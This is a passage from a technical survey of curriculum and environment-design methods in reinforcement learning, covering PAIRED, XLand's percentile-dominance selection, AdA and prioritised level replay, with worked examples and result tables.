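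The reward in the maze experiments does not meet the first condition. Successes score from 0.1 to almost 1 and failures score 0, so successes differ by up to about 0.9, while the gap between a failure and the lowest success is only 0.1. Suppose only two policies are available. The thorough policy solves every maze, but takes 150 steps on an easy maze that the hasty policy solves in 10. The hasty policy fails a hard maze that the thorough policy solves in 200 steps. The thorough policy's largest regret is 0.964 − 0.46 = 0.504, on the easy maze, and the hasty policy's is 0.28, on the hard maze. Minimax regret therefore selects the hasty policy, although the thorough policy never fails. A designer can avoid this by keeping the bonus for speed below half of the maximum reward.

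The third condition is harder to meet. If the goal is behind one of two identical doors and the agent can open only one, no policy succeeds in both cases, so the theorem gives no guarantee, even for other tasks.

### Transfer to new mazes and robots

The mazes had 13 × 13 tiles inside a border wall, and the agent saw only a 5 × 5 patch around it. The generator could place up to 50 wall blocks. Dennis and colleagues compared PAIRED with random mazes, with a generator rewarded for low returns, and with a version of that second method that used small populations of generators and agents. This last version was their closest approximation to POET. PAIRED's agents learned to solve longer mazes than agents trained by the other three methods.

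To measure transfer, Dennis and colleagues tested agents from five training runs of each method, with ten trials per agent on each test maze. All the methods did well on an empty grid. The differences were largest on the two complex human-designed mazes from the earlier comparison:

| Training method | Labyrinth | Maze |
|---|---|---|
| PAIRED | 40% | 18% |
| Generator rewarded for low returns | 10% | 0% |
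| Random mazes | 0% | 0% |

PAIRED's percentages correspond to 20 and 9 successes out of 50 trials each. The agents had not trained on the test mazes, but the researchers chose the training settings by testing agents on other mazes, including a different labyrinth. They searched the same settings for the generator rewarded for low returns, so this tuning does not explain PAIRED's advantage over that generator. However, the tuning may have made the success rates higher than a designer would get without knowing what kind of maze to expect.

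PAIRED also depended on how the generator built its mazes. In another version, the generator went through the grid tile by tile and chose whether to place a wall, the goal, the agent or nothing. The mazes that agents solved then averaged about 2 steps in length, down from about 15. Dennis and colleagues suggest that an untrained generator of this kind builds mostly impossible mazes. Neither agent can then learn, and the generator gets no regret signal to improve its mazes. Regret removes the incentive to build impossible tasks, but some early tasks must still be solvable by chance.

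In the hopper experiment, PAIRED's generator set its forces based only on the time step and applied the same forces to both agents. The task stayed feasible even after the generator reached full strength, and the trained policy performed better under changes in mass and friction than the policy trained against the earlier adversary.

A related robotics trial by Dennis and colleagues failed, according to Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) in *AI Finds A Way*. The generator could change the resistance of a joint during the episode, and it appeared to tell the two agents apart, applying stronger forces to the protagonist and making the task easier for the antagonist. The researchers did not fully establish how it did this, but the agents may have begun to visit different states, which would have let the generator infer which agent it was facing. The difference between the returns no longer measured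 regret, because the agents were no longer performing the same task.

### Does training reach the equilibrium?

The guarantee of minimax regret applies only at an equilibrium, and Dennis and colleagues did not prove that training reaches one. Monette, Letcher and colleagues (2025) argue in *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design* that it probably doesn't. The original analysis uses a game in which each player has a finite list of strategies and can mix them in any proportions. In practice, the agent and the generator are neural networks, and training adjusts their weights. Regret is neither convex in the agent's weights nor concave in the generator's, so the minimax theorem does not apply, and gradient training may cycle or settle at a point that is not an equilibrium.

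Monette and colleagues replaced the generator network with adjustable probabilities over a finite list of tasks. They added a bonus for spreading the probability widely, and updated the probabilities with much larger steps than they used for the agent. Under further assumptions about the networks, they proved that the best point reached in training comes close to one where neither side can gain much from a small change. Such a point is only locally optimal, so a policy with much lower maximum regret may exist. In their experiments, they relaxed some of the assumptions because this gave better results. Their method beat earlier ones in two of three environments.

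### Weak antagonists

*Adversarial Environment Generation for Learning to Navigate the Web* (Gur, Jaques and colleagues, 2021) points out that if the antagonist stops improving, the protagonist only has to match it. Suppose a perfect agent would score 0.91 on a maze where both players score 0. The true regret is 0.91, but PAIRED's estimate is 0, the same as for a maze with no route to the goal, so the generator gets no reward for building the maze again.

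Gur and colleagues trained agents to fill in forms on websites that a generator assembled from 40 kinds of page element, such as menus and text boxes. PAIRED failed to learn. One reason they give is that the two agents had very similar returns early in training, so the estimated regret was close to zero. They made two changes. In Flexible PAIRED, whichever agent does better on a website serves as the antagonist:

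estimated regret = max(R₁, R₂) − ½(R₁ + R₂)

Here R₁ and R₂ are the returns of the two agents, and the formula equals half the difference between them. The estimate is never negative, and it rewards the generator for building tasks that only one agent solves. It is still zero if both fail equally, so the second change rewards the generator for using few page elements while the better agent's returns are low and more once they rise. With both changes, agents succeeded more than 80% of the time on the easiest of four levels of test websites.

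Dennis and colleagues had tried a flexible antagonist in their mazes, and the resulting agents transferred less well than those from ordinary PAIRED, though still better than agents trained without regret. Their explanation is that the generator cannot coordinate with an antagonist whose identity keeps changing, and the minimax regret proof assumes that it can. The opposite results in the mazes and the web tasks suggest that the better choice depends on the environment. In the web tasks, getting any signal early in training seems to have mattered more than meeting the theorem's conditions.

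### Stabilising the generator

Mediratta, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary*, investigated why PAIRED performs poorly in practice. The generator is difficult to train because it may have to make dozens of choices to build a maze before it receives any reward, and the reward for the same maze changes as the agents improve. In their experiments, the generator's choices became almost deterministic too early, and it kept building a narrow range of mazes with few walls.

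They found a different failure in a car-racing simulator, where the generator drew a track by choosing 12 points. The antagonist got ahead early and the protagonist never caught up. After about 2 million training steps the tracks became much simpler, but after 5 million the protagonist still could not drive round them, while the antagonist handled them easily. The generator was building easy tasks that only the antagonist could solve, which is what its reward encourages. But the protagonist did not learn from them, so its regret stayed high and the generator kept being rewarded for the same kind of track.

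Mediratta and colleagues tried two main remedies. The first gave the generator and both agents an entropy bonus, an extra reward for keeping their choices varied. The second trained the protagonist to imitate the antagonist's actions as well as to earn reward. They tested both remedies on 12 mazes after training with a budget of 25 wall blocks. The comparison method, Robust PLR, has no trained generator and instead makes mazes at random and replays those with high estimated regret.

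| Method | Mean success rate on 12 test mazes |
|---|---|
| PAIRED | 24% |
| PAIRED with imitation | 18% |
| PAIRED with entropy bonus | 45% |
| PAIRED with both | 59% |
| Robust PLR | 64% |

Imitation alone did not help, perhaps because the generator was still producing a narrow set of mazes for both agents. Part of the gain from the entropy bonus may reflect a weak baseline. The PAIRED runs in this comparison had no such bonus, although Dennis and colleagues had used one for the generator in their transfer experiments. The best combination also varied, so a designer with a new environment would have to test which version works best. When training mazes could have up to 60 blocks, the entropy bonus worked best without imitation. In car racing, the best version had the bonus and made each agent imitate the other, and it clearly beat Robust PLR on copies of real Formula 1 tracks.

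Trained generators are still difficult to use. In *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026) write that replaying random tasks still tends to work better, mainly because a trained generator gets little information about which of its choices mattered. Their generator, DEGen, builds each part of a maze only when the agent is about to see it, so it can receive reward throughout the episode and makes no choices about areas the agent never visits. Combined with a new estimate of regret, DEGen matched or beat replay methods in small mazes and did much better in larger ones, where random generation seldom produces the hardest kinds of task.

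## Pareto comparison of score percentiles in XLand, 2021 to 2023

PAIRED and its successors search for tasks on which an agent has high regret. Stooke and colleagues, the Open-Ended Learning Team at DeepMind, instead compared agents by their scores across a large set of tasks. They counted one agent as better than another only if it did at least as well at every score percentile, from its worst task to its median task, and better at at least one. They used a shortened version of this test to decide which agents to copy during training.

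### The XLand environment

AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and other board games, had to train separately on each game. DeepMind (2021) cited this limitation as a reason for building XLand, a simulated 3D environment that can generate an enormous number of games.

An XLand task combines a world, a game and one or two co-players. The world is a landscape of floors and ramps with objects that players can carry. The game gives each player a goal made of relations such as "near", "see", "hold" and "on", joined by "and", "or" and "not". In hide and seek, for example, the seeker's goal is to see the hider, and the hider's goal is not to be seen by the seeker. The co-players' policies count as part of the task, so the same game in the same world is a different task against a stronger rival.

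An episode lasts 900 steps, or two minutes of simulated time. The agent earns a reward of 1 on each step when its goal holds and 0 otherwise. It sees the world through a first-person camera and can read its own goal, but it can't observe the other players' goals or its own reward. Stooke and colleagues calculate that goals with three alternatives of three conditions each already allow more than 10³⁷ different two-player games.

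### Why neither the average nor the minimum would do

An agent that starts next to the right object can earn reward for nearly all of the 900 steps. If it has to carry the object across the map against a rival, even the best policy might earn it for only 40. In a plain average, raising the first return from 800 to 840 offsets a drop in the second from 40 to 0. Rescaling the returns fixes this, but not the problem of hidden failures described earlier. Stooke and colleagues consider that problem worse when no particular test distribution matters, as in XLand, where the aim was general ability.

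The minimum score was no use for comparing agents either, because a few per cent of the XLand test tasks were impossible, so every agent had a worst score of 0.

Stooke and colleagues wanted agents that fail completely on as few tasks as possible and are competent on as many as possible, and preferred broad ability to narrow expertise. They argue that no single number can express these aims, because the aims do not determine which agent is better for every pair.

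### How the measure works

The calculation has four steps:

1. For each goal g, average the agent's return over worlds, separately for each co-player and co-player's goal, and keep the lowest of these averages, perf(π, g).
2. Find the mixture of known agents with the highest perf on the same goal. Its value, norm(g), is the estimate of the best achievable return.
3. Divide to get the normalised score, perf(π, g) / norm(g).
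4. Sort the agent's normalised scores over all goals, and record the score at each whole percentile from 0 to 50.

The result is a list of 51 numbers. The 0th percentile is the worst normalised score, and the 50th is the median.

A game modelled on rock-paper-scissors shows why step 2 uses a mixture. Each player can pick up a yellow, purple or black sphere, and each colour earns reward against only one of the others. Suppose the known agents are three specialists, one for each colour, and a winning choice earns 600. Each specialist has a worst score of 0, because some co-player counters it. A mixture that picks each specialist a third of the time averages 200 against any of them, so norm(g) is 200. A new agent whose lowest average against any co-player is 150 then has a normalised score of 0.75.

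The measure therefore handles three kinds of uncertainty differently. It averages over worlds, as expected return does, and takes the minimum over co-players, as in Wald's game against nature. It keeps the distribution of scores across goals, at least up to the median.

One minus the normalised score is the regret divided by the best achievable return, so an agent with a higher 0th percentile has a smaller maximum regret in these rescaled units. The two measures differ on impossible tasks. Every policy has zero regret on such a task, but in XLand every agent scores 0 on it, so the task takes up a place at the bottom of each agent's ranked scores. These zeros don't prevent one agent from dominating another, because dominance allows ties.

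### Applying it to the earlier example

The three policies from the earlier example have the following normalised scores if the tasks count equally and each score is divided by the best achievable return on its task:

| | Lowest | Middle | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Policy 2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Policy 3 | 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.9 |

Policy 2 dominates policy 1 when their scores are sorted, because it is better at the lowest and middle ranks and equal at the highest. It does not dominate task by task, because policy 1 is better on task A. Sorting ignores which task each score came from, so policy 2's top score on task C is treated as equivalent to policy 1's top score on task A.

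Policies 2 and 3 are incomparable because policy 2 has the higher worst score and policy 3 has the higher middle score, and dominance does not define a trade-off rate between the two. Policies 1 and 3 are also incomparable over the full range, because policy 1 has the higher top score. But Stooke and colleagues compare percentiles only up to the median, which is the middle score here, and over that range policy 3 dominates policy 1.

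Over the full range, this is the relation that economists call first-order stochastic dominance. One distribution of scores dominates another if, for every threshold x, the fraction of tasks with a score of at most x is no larger, and for some x it is smaller:

F(x) ≤ G(x) for every x, with < for at least one x

Here F is the fraction for the better policy and G is the fraction for the other. Equivalently, applying any non-decreasing function to the scores gives the better policy an average at least as high as the other's. Someone who cares mostly about very low scores and someone who cares mostly about top scores would therefore agree on the ranking.

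Comparing percentiles only up to the median weakens this guarantee. The better agent's minimum, and its CVaR for every α up to 0.5, are still at least as high, but its mean can be lower. Suppose a specialist scores 1 on 49% of games and 0 on the rest, while a weak generalist scores 0.05 on all of them. The generalist dominates because the specialist scores 0 at every percentile up to the median, even though the specialist's mean is almost ten times as high. Stooke and colleagues chose the cut-off to favour breadth.

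Unlike dominance on individual tasks, dominance on percentiles also depends on how often each task occurs. With the original probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, policy 1's median normalised score is 1 and policy 2's is 0.6, so policy 2 no longer dominates. For this reason, the team balanced its evaluation games by how competitive they were, how evenly matched the players' goals were, and how many conditions and alternatives the goals contained, rather than sampling the games purely at random.

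The rankings can change when someone finds a better policy, as they can under Savage's rule. If a new policy scored 0.4 on task C, twice the previous best, policy 2's sorted scores would become 0.5, 0.6 and 0.6, and policy 1's would become 0, 0.25 and 1. Policy 2 would still dominate up to the median, but not over the full range.

### Gradient updates and task filters

Training in XLand works on three timescales. On the shortest, which lasts seconds, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts each agent's network to raise its expected return on its current training tasks. Percentiles and dominance affect what an agent learns only through the choice of tasks and agents.

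A program proposes tasks at random and rejects any that share a world or game with the evaluation sets. The agent then plays ten episodes of each proposed task, and so does a control policy that acts at random. The task enters the agent's training set only if it passes three filters:

- The agent seldom achieves a high return.
- The agent often beats the control policy by a set margin.
- The control policy has a low average return.

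The filters remove tasks that the agent has mastered, tasks that are still too hard, and tasks that need no skill. Five thresholds define these criteria. In one example setting, the agent has to beat the control policy by at least 2 in all ten episodes. In another, a single return above 450 excludes the task.

The second filter rejects both impossible tasks and possible tasks that the agent cannot yet begin to solve, because the agent cannot beat random play on either. The method therefore excludes the agent's worst tasks from training, whereas a generator following Wald's rule would choose them. The agent's lowest scores can rise only if skills from easier tasks carry over, or if a hard task later becomes easy enough to pass the filters. Learnability, a measure that later methods use to choose tasks, also favours tasks that an agent solves some of the time.

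The worlds came from an earlier process of the same kind. An agent whose only goal was to reach a particular object trained on a set of landscapes that at first contained just one open room. The program repeatedly altered a landscape at random and added the new version to the set if the agent scored in at least one of 100 episodes but in fewer than half. Stooke and colleagues drew evaluation worlds from every stage of this process and generated training worlds in a similar way. The test tasks were new to the agents but of the same general kind as the training tasks.

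From the third generation of agents onwards, the filters selected stronger co-players, more competitive games and goals that could be met in fewer ways. This happened because the agents had become too good at the easier tasks, even though nobody had programmed the filters to favour these features.

### Selection by dominance

On the second timescale, a matter of hours, the team trained a population of agents with a method from *Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (2017). The agents train in parallel, and from time to time a weak agent copies the network weights of a stronger one, along with a slightly altered version of its hyperparameters, the settings that control training. The 2017 paper reported its results as averages. In a set of 3D games called DeepMind Lab, for example, the method raised an agent's score, averaged over all levels, from 93% to 106% of human performance.

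Stooke and colleagues included the filter thresholds among the hyperparameters. In POET, people had set such thresholds by hand for one walker. In XLand, an agent whose thresholds produced useful training tasks was more likely to do well and pass those thresholds on.

From the third generation on, the team chose which agents to copy by dominance, but on only three of the 51 percentiles. After an initial period, the program compared the agents every 100 million steps, or about every half hour. Agent X could replace agent Y under three conditions:

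- X's normalised score was at least as high as Y's at the 10th, 20th and 50th percentiles.
- The sum of X's three scores was more than 1.01 times the sum of Y's.
- Y had not been replaced in the last 250 million steps.

If several pairs qualified, the program chose the pair with the largest ratio of sums.

Suppose that Y scores 0.40, 0.55 and 0.90 at the three percentiles. An agent with 0.45, 0.60 and 0.92 can replace it, because it is better at all three and the ratio is about 1.06. An agent with 0.60, 0.80 and 0.89 cannot, despite a ratio of 1.24, because its median is 0.01 lower. Selecting by the average of the three scores would have picked this second agent. Requiring dominance prevents any loss at the median, but here it also rules out a gain of 0.20 at the 10th percentile.

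The three percentiles do not measure how badly an agent does on its worst tasks. An agent could drop to 0 on everything below its 10th percentile without changing any of the percentiles that decide its survival. The rule is therefore robust to impossible tasks, but it does not prevent rare disasters, which were one reason for looking beyond the average.

Checking only three percentiles makes it easier to rank agents. If the order of two agents at each percentile were an independent coin toss, one would dominate the other a quarter of the time with three percentiles and almost never with 51. In practice, an agent's percentiles tend to rise and fall together, so dominance is more common than this, but adding percentiles can never make it more likely.

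### Generations of agents

On the third timescale, days, the team trained five populations in succession. After each one, it chose the best agent to teach the next generation, serve as a new co-player, and contribute to the estimates of the best achievable return that guided selection. A high normalised score therefore became harder to get with each generation.

The teaching method is distillation, in which a new network learns to match an old network's action probabilities. It was used only for the first 4 billion steps, roughly a day of training, and only when the agent was not already earning reward. This was meant to help the new agent find reward without imitating everything the teacher did.

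The first two generations trained with a different reward, which the team called self reward-play. The agent earned reward each time it changed whether its goal was true. If the goal was to have a cube near a sphere, it had to bring them together, separate them, and bring them together again. This resembles the game between Alice and Bob described earlier, with one agent in both roles. Self reward-play encouraged the agent to interact with objects. Under the ordinary reward, an agent that cannot see whether it is scoring has a reason to leave things alone, since any change might reduce its reward.

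In these two generations, the team selected agents by participation rather than dominance. Participation is the percentage of tasks on which an agent earns any reward. In later generations, the team used dominance to choose which agents to copy within a population, but chose the teacher for the next generation only by the highest score at the 10th percentile.

### Results on the test tasks

The test set combined each of 1,678 world-game pairs with each of seven co-players, for a total of 11,746 tasks. The co-players included one that did nothing, one that acted at random, and agents from earlier phases of the project. The set stayed the same for all generations.

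| | After generation 2 | After generation 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Participation | 91% | 95% |
| 10th percentile of normalised score | 23% | 82% |
| Median normalised score | 79% | 112% |

The median can exceed 100% because the test scores are relative to a fixed set of earlier agents, which the new agent could beat. The 82% figure means that on nine-tenths of the tasks, the new agent got at least 82% of the score of the best mixture of those earlier agents. A perfect policy might do much better than that mixture, so the new agent's true regret is unknown.

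The final agent never scored on the remaining 5% of tasks. Stooke and colleagues inspected these and concluded that they were impossible even for a human. Most required the agent to make its opponent hold an object or stand on a certain floor, and in one task a simulation fault put the object out of reach. The agent earned some reward on every other test task, but participation is a weak standard because one rewarded step out of 900 is enough.

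The team also wrote 42 tasks by hand, many of which the generator was unlikely to produce. The agent averaged 585 on these, which is at least 65% of the optimum because no return can exceed 900. It never scored on six of them. In some tasks, a chasm separated the agent from its target, and the agent fell in and could not get out. The training worlds had no such traps. In another, a co-player followed the agent, which had to lead it to a particular floor. The agent failed at first but learned to do this reliably after 30 minutes of further training, so the task was possible. The agent's nearly complete coverage of the generated tasks therefore does not extend to every solvable task in XLand.

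### What caused the improvement

The gains between generations 2 and 5 coincided with several changes. The generation 2 agents had trained with self reward-play, which does not teach an agent to keep its goal satisfied. Stooke and colleagues say that generation 3 quickly overtook them because it trained on the true reward. Later generations also had better teachers, stronger co-players and more accumulated training.

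The team removed parts of the method to measure their effects. In one experiment, agents trained from scratch with self reward-play and task filtering reached 84% participation after 16 billion steps. Removing either part lowered participation considerably, and when both were removed, the agents learned nothing useful.

Another experiment used a setting similar to generation 3 and measured the 10th percentile after 20 billion steps. Replacing population-based training with eight agents that trained separately, with different settings, reduced the best agent's score by about 20%. Also removing the part of the network that estimated the value of each alternative in a goal reduced it by about another 30%. Removing only the task filters reduced the score by about 65%.

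Only the first of these changes involves dominance. Without population-based training, agents no longer copied weights from each other, and their learning rates and filter thresholds no longer changed during training. Any of these differences could account for the 20%. The paper does not compare selection by dominance with selection by average score, in either its main text or its appendix, so its results don't show that the Pareto rule caused the improvement. A direct test would be to train two populations that differ only in whether they choose agents to copy by dominance or by mean normalised score. A third population, selected on the 10th percentile alone, would show whether protecting the median makes any difference.

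A final experiment supports the use of generations. Generation 4 was kept running alongside generation 5, and generation 5 did better even when both had trained for the same length of time. But both generations used the same selection rule, so the comparison is not evidence about dominance.

### AdA and later systems

DeepMind dropped most of the selection procedure for its next large XLand agent. In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, Bauer, Baumli and colleagues (2023) trained AdA (Adaptive Agent) to learn new tasks by trial and error. They added rules to XLand that make some objects disappear and others appear when a condition holds, such as a yellow sphere being near a black cube. Some rules are hidden from the agent, which gets several attempts at the same task and keeps its memory between them. AdA's final score improved on over 80% of 1,000 test tasks when it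 had more attempts. On 30 tasks written by hand, it improved over successive attempts about as quickly as human players did.

AdA kept distillation from a smaller teacher but did not use the earlier project's population-based training or special exploration rewards, and its filter thresholds stayed fixed. The new filter compared the agent with a policy that does nothing. It accepted tasks on which the agent did better than that policy, and also some on which it did clearly worse, provided that the agent's scores varied enough between episodes.

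Bauer and colleagues also adapted Robust PLR, the method from the maze comparison that replays tasks with high estimated regret, and used it for their main agents. Both the filter and replay strongly outperformed sampling tasks uniformly at random. Replay beat the filter, particularly when the agent had many attempts, so regret replaced dominance as the guide to training.

Bauer and colleagues still used percentiles to report results. They divided each score by that of a copy of AdA fine-tuned on the test tasks, then gave the median and often the 20th percentile. They explain that a 20th percentile of 0.5 means the agent scores at least 0.5 on 80% of tasks, whereas an average can rise because of improvement on a few outliers.

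Larger networks, longer memory and a larger pool of training tasks all raised the scores, and the effect was especially clear at the 20th percentile. The agents in these comparisons trained on tasks that were filtered without using regret or dominance. An agent's weaker results can therefore improve a good deal without an objective that targets them. Each setting had only one training run, which limits the evidence, although Bauer and colleagues report that results varied little between runs.

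Bauer and colleagues still used a Pareto rule, but only to choose hyperparameters for their best agent, not in the training itself. They took each agent's median score over the hand-written tasks for 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and 13 attempts. One agent ranked above another only if it was at least as good for every number of attempts and better for at least one. This prevented them from trading performance on the first attempt for faster learning later. The rule compared agents at each number of attempts, not at each percentile of tasks.

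Other researchers have adopted the XLand environment more than the Pareto criterion. *XLand-MiniGrid* (Nikulin, Kurenkov and colleagues, 2023) rebuilds XLand's system of rules and goals in a simple grid world that runs at millions of steps per second, and provides benchmarks containing millions of tasks. *XLand-100B* (2024) is a large reinforcement learning dataset based on XLand-MiniGrid.

Two later studies of population-based training rank agents by one number. *Benchmarking Population-Based Reinforcement Learning across Robotic Tasks with GPU-Accelerated Simulation* (2024) replaces the quarter of agents that have the lowest average returns with copies of agents from the top quarter. *Multiple-Frequencies Population-Based Training* (2025) divides the population into groups, makes such replacements at a different interval in each group, and ranks the agents within each group by a single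 fitness score. Replacing a fixed share of the population requires a complete ranking, which dominance usually cannot provide. No later system appears to use dominance over task percentiles as its training rule.

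## Replaying and editing high-regret tasks, 2021 to 2022

PAIRED trains a generator and an antagonist that are not needed after training. Replay methods use neither. They generate random tasks with a program, keep the most useful ones in a buffer, and roughly estimate the agent's regret from its own predictions.

### Prioritised level replay

Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel (2020), in *Prioritized Level Replay*, kept the training tasks (which they call "levels") fixed and changed only how often an agent plays each one. Their method, PLR, only needs a way to load the same task again, for example from its random seed, and doesn't need control over how tasks are built.

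After each episode, PLR scores the task by the average size of the errors in the agent's value estimate V(s), which predicts the return from state s onwards. Many reinforcement learning algorithms train this estimate alongside the policy. The errors are small on tasks the agent has mastered and on tasks far beyond its ability, where it correctly predicts failure. They tend to be largest on tasks it has just begun to solve.

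The probability of replaying task i is:

P(i) = (1 − ρ) · rankᵢ^(−1/β) / Σⱼ rankⱼ^(−1/β) + ρ · (c − cᵢ) / Σⱼ (c − cⱼ)

Here rankᵢ is 1 for the task with the highest score, c is the number of episodes so far, and cᵢ is the episode in which the agent last played task i. The term weighted by ρ favors tasks whose scores are out of date. A small β concentrates replay on the highest-ranked tasks. At β = 0.3 and ρ = 0.3, the settings used in later maze experiments, the top task gets about 61% of all replays until its score drops.

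On Procgen, PLR raised returns on unseen tasks by an average of 28% over uniform sampling, with significant gains in 10 of the 16 games. It helped only when ρ was strictly between 0 and 1, so that both parts of the formula affected sampling. In one family of grid mazes, agents trained with PLR on 6,000 tasks did better on unseen tasks than agents that sampled uniformly from all of the roughly 4 billion tasks.

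### Why the robust version trains on less data

Prediction error is not regret, and PLR came with no guarantee about the worst case. Jiang, Dennis and colleagues supplied one in *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design*, for a modified method that they called robust PLR. It repeats these steps:

1. With probability p, choose a task from the buffer. Otherwise, make a new one at random.
2. Let the agent play the task, and estimate its regret from the episode.
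3. Update the policy only if the task came from the buffer.
4. Store the new estimate. If the buffer is full, a new task has to outscore the stored task that is least likely to be replayed, and then takes its place.

In the original PLR, the agent also learned from new tasks. In the robust version, it learns only from replayed ones, so with a replay probability of p = 0.5, the value in the main experiments, it learns from about half of the episodes it plays.

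The argument for discarding the other half treats training as a game with two teachers, one that picks the tasks with the highest regret and one that picks at random. If the agent learns from both, its best policy is the one with the highest average return on the mixture, which may not be a minimax regret policy. The paper proves this with an example. Here it is with numbers filled in:

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Any other task |
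|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Policy B | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Policy C | 0.6 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Policy D | 0 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

An agent that tosses a coin between A and B has a regret of 0.5 on tasks 1 and 2 and 0.3 elsewhere. No mixture has a lower maximum regret. An agent that tosses a coin between C and D has a regret of 0.7 on tasks 1 and 2.

Suppose there are so many other tasks that random choice almost never produces task 1 or 2, while the regret teacher picks each of them half the time. If half of the agent's training comes from random choice and half from the regret teacher, A and B average 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.25. C and D average 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.30, so the agent settles on C and D, which have the larger maximum regret. If it learns only from the regret teacher, A and B average 0.5 against 0.3 for C and D, and the agent settles on A and B.

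In general, when the agent learns from both teachers, the maximum regret of its equilibrium policy exceeds the optimum by at most 2(1 − p) times the range of possible returns. At p = 0.5 this is the whole range, so the bound guarantees nothing. If the agent isn't updated on random tasks, the random teacher no longer affects what it learns. The game is then the same zero-sum game as in the proof for PAIRED, so the agent's equilibrium policy is a minimax regret policy.

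The proof assumes that the teacher has access to the true regret and can choose any task, but a real buffer contains only tasks that the random program has generated. As with PAIRED, there is no proof that training reaches the equilibrium.

### Two substitutes for regret

Both scores start from the value estimate. For an episode of T steps, numbered from 0 to T − 1, the prediction error at step t is:

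δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

where rₜ is the reward, γ is the discount factor, and V is 0 once the episode has ended. The error is positive when things turn out better than predicted.

**Positive value loss** adds up the current and later errors at each step, replaces negative totals with 0, and averages over the episode:

PVL = (1/T) Σₜ max(0, Σₖ₌ₜ (γλ)^(k−t) δₖ)

The inner sum runs from step t to the end of the episode, and λ, between 0 and 1, controls how much later errors count.

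**Maximum Monte Carlo**, or MaxMC, compares the predictions with R_max, the highest return the agent has ever had on the task:

MaxMC = (1/T) Σₜ (R_max − V(sₜ))

Suppose an agent earns a single reward of 0.8 at the end of a three-step episode, with γ = 1 and λ = 0.5, on a task where it once earned 0.9.

| Step | V(s) | Reward | δ | Weighted sum of errors | Counted in PVL | R_max − V(s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
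| 0 | 0.6 | 0 | −0.4 | −0.175 | 0 | 0.3 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.4 |
| Average | | | | | **0.25** | **0.47** |

If the agent had failed at the last step and earned nothing, PVL would have dropped to about 0.02, while MaxMC would have stayed at 0.47. PVL is therefore too low on solvable tasks that the agent usually fails. Mead and colleagues criticize PVL for this, noting that agents tend to do worse than predicted on hard tasks and that PVL leaves those errors out. MaxMC avoids the problem only if the agent has succeeded at least once. If it has always failed and expects to fail again, both scores are 0, the same as for a maze with no route to the goal.

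Both scores overestimate regret when rewards depend on luck. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a task's reward is 1 or 0, whatever the agent does. Regret is zero and a correct V is 0.5, but PVL averages 0.25, and MaxMC is 0.5 once the agent has received a reward of 1. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) warns that such errors can direct training towards tasks where poor results are due to chance.

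MaxMC has another upward bias when γ is below 1. As *TRACED* (2025) notes, R_max is an undiscounted return, whereas V predicts a discounted one. In the maze experiments, γ was 0.995, and reaching the goal in T steps earned 1 − T/250. A maze that the agent always solves by the shortest route, in 100 steps, would have a MaxMC score of about 0.13 even if every prediction were correct. In measurements from 2024 onwards, the scores often tracked regret poorly.

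### Results in mazes and car racing

Jiang, Dennis and colleagues trained agents on mazes with at most 25 wall blocks and tested them on eight other mazes. They ran each method ten times, for 250 million steps per run, and gave each agent 100 attempts at each test maze.

| Training method | Mean test return |
|---|---|
| Generator rewarded for low returns | 0.0 |
| PAIRED | 0.2 |
| Random mazes | 0.4 |
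| PLR | 0.5 |
| Robust PLR | 0.6 |
| Robust PLR, 500 million steps | 0.7 |

Robust PLR needs 500 million steps to make as many policy updates as PLR makes in 250 million. With updates matched this way, Robust PLR's advantage over PLR and over training on random mazes was statistically significant. Adding replay buffers to PAIRED raised its mean from 0.2 to 0.4. The researchers suggest that only a few features of a maze matter much for regret, in which case random search can find good mazes faster than a generator can learn to build them.

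The maze results may favor replay because the team chose its settings by testing agents on three of the eight test mazes, and the replay methods had more settings to tune. Replay's advantage also depended on the limit of 25 blocks. With a limit of 50, random mazes were complex enough that agents trained on them solved nearly all the test mazes after 500 million steps, as did agents trained with replay. Agents trained with PAIRED did worse than those trained on random mazes. The original PAIRED experiments had used a limit of 50 for PAIRED but 25 for the random baseline, so part of PAIRED's reported lead may have come from the higher limit.

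A faster reimplementation further weakened the case for replay. In *JaxUED*, Coward, Beukman and Foerster (2024) found that agents trained on random mazes with up to 60 walls had a mean success rate of 69% on held-out mazes, against 72% for PLR and 66% for robust PLR. With a limit of 25 walls, where replay had seemed most useful, training on random mazes did better, at 54% against 47% for PLR and 46% for robust PLR. Their random baseline kept unfinished episodes, which replay-style code can discard, and this may explain part of the change from earlier results. In a test of another software library, *Abstractions for Scaling Reinforcement Learning in JAX* (2026) reports mean returns on eight held-out mazes of 0.21 for random mazes and 0.16 for PLR.

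The car-racing results favour replay more clearly. The simulator and Formula 1 test tracks are the same as before, but here the training program chose each track's 12 points at random. No choice of 12 points can reproduce the 20 test tracks. A full lap earns 1,000, minus 0.1 for every time step.

| Training method | Mean return, 20 tracks | Mean return on the worst of the 20 |
|---|---|---|
| PAIRED | 19 | −119 |
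| Random tracks | 341 | 115 |
| PLR | 408 | 84 |
| Robust PLR | 534 | 228 |
| AttentionAgent | 477 | −192 |

Among the methods that changed only the training tasks, Robust PLR had the highest mean return or was level with PLR on every track, with half as many policy updates as PLR. AttentionAgent, an earlier agent with a different network, trained for 8.2 billion steps, and its figures come from a single trained agent. AttentionAgent beat PLR on average but had a negative return on the United States track. PLR beat training on random tracks on average but not on the worst track, where the difference is within the noise.

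### ACCEL: editing the tasks in the buffer

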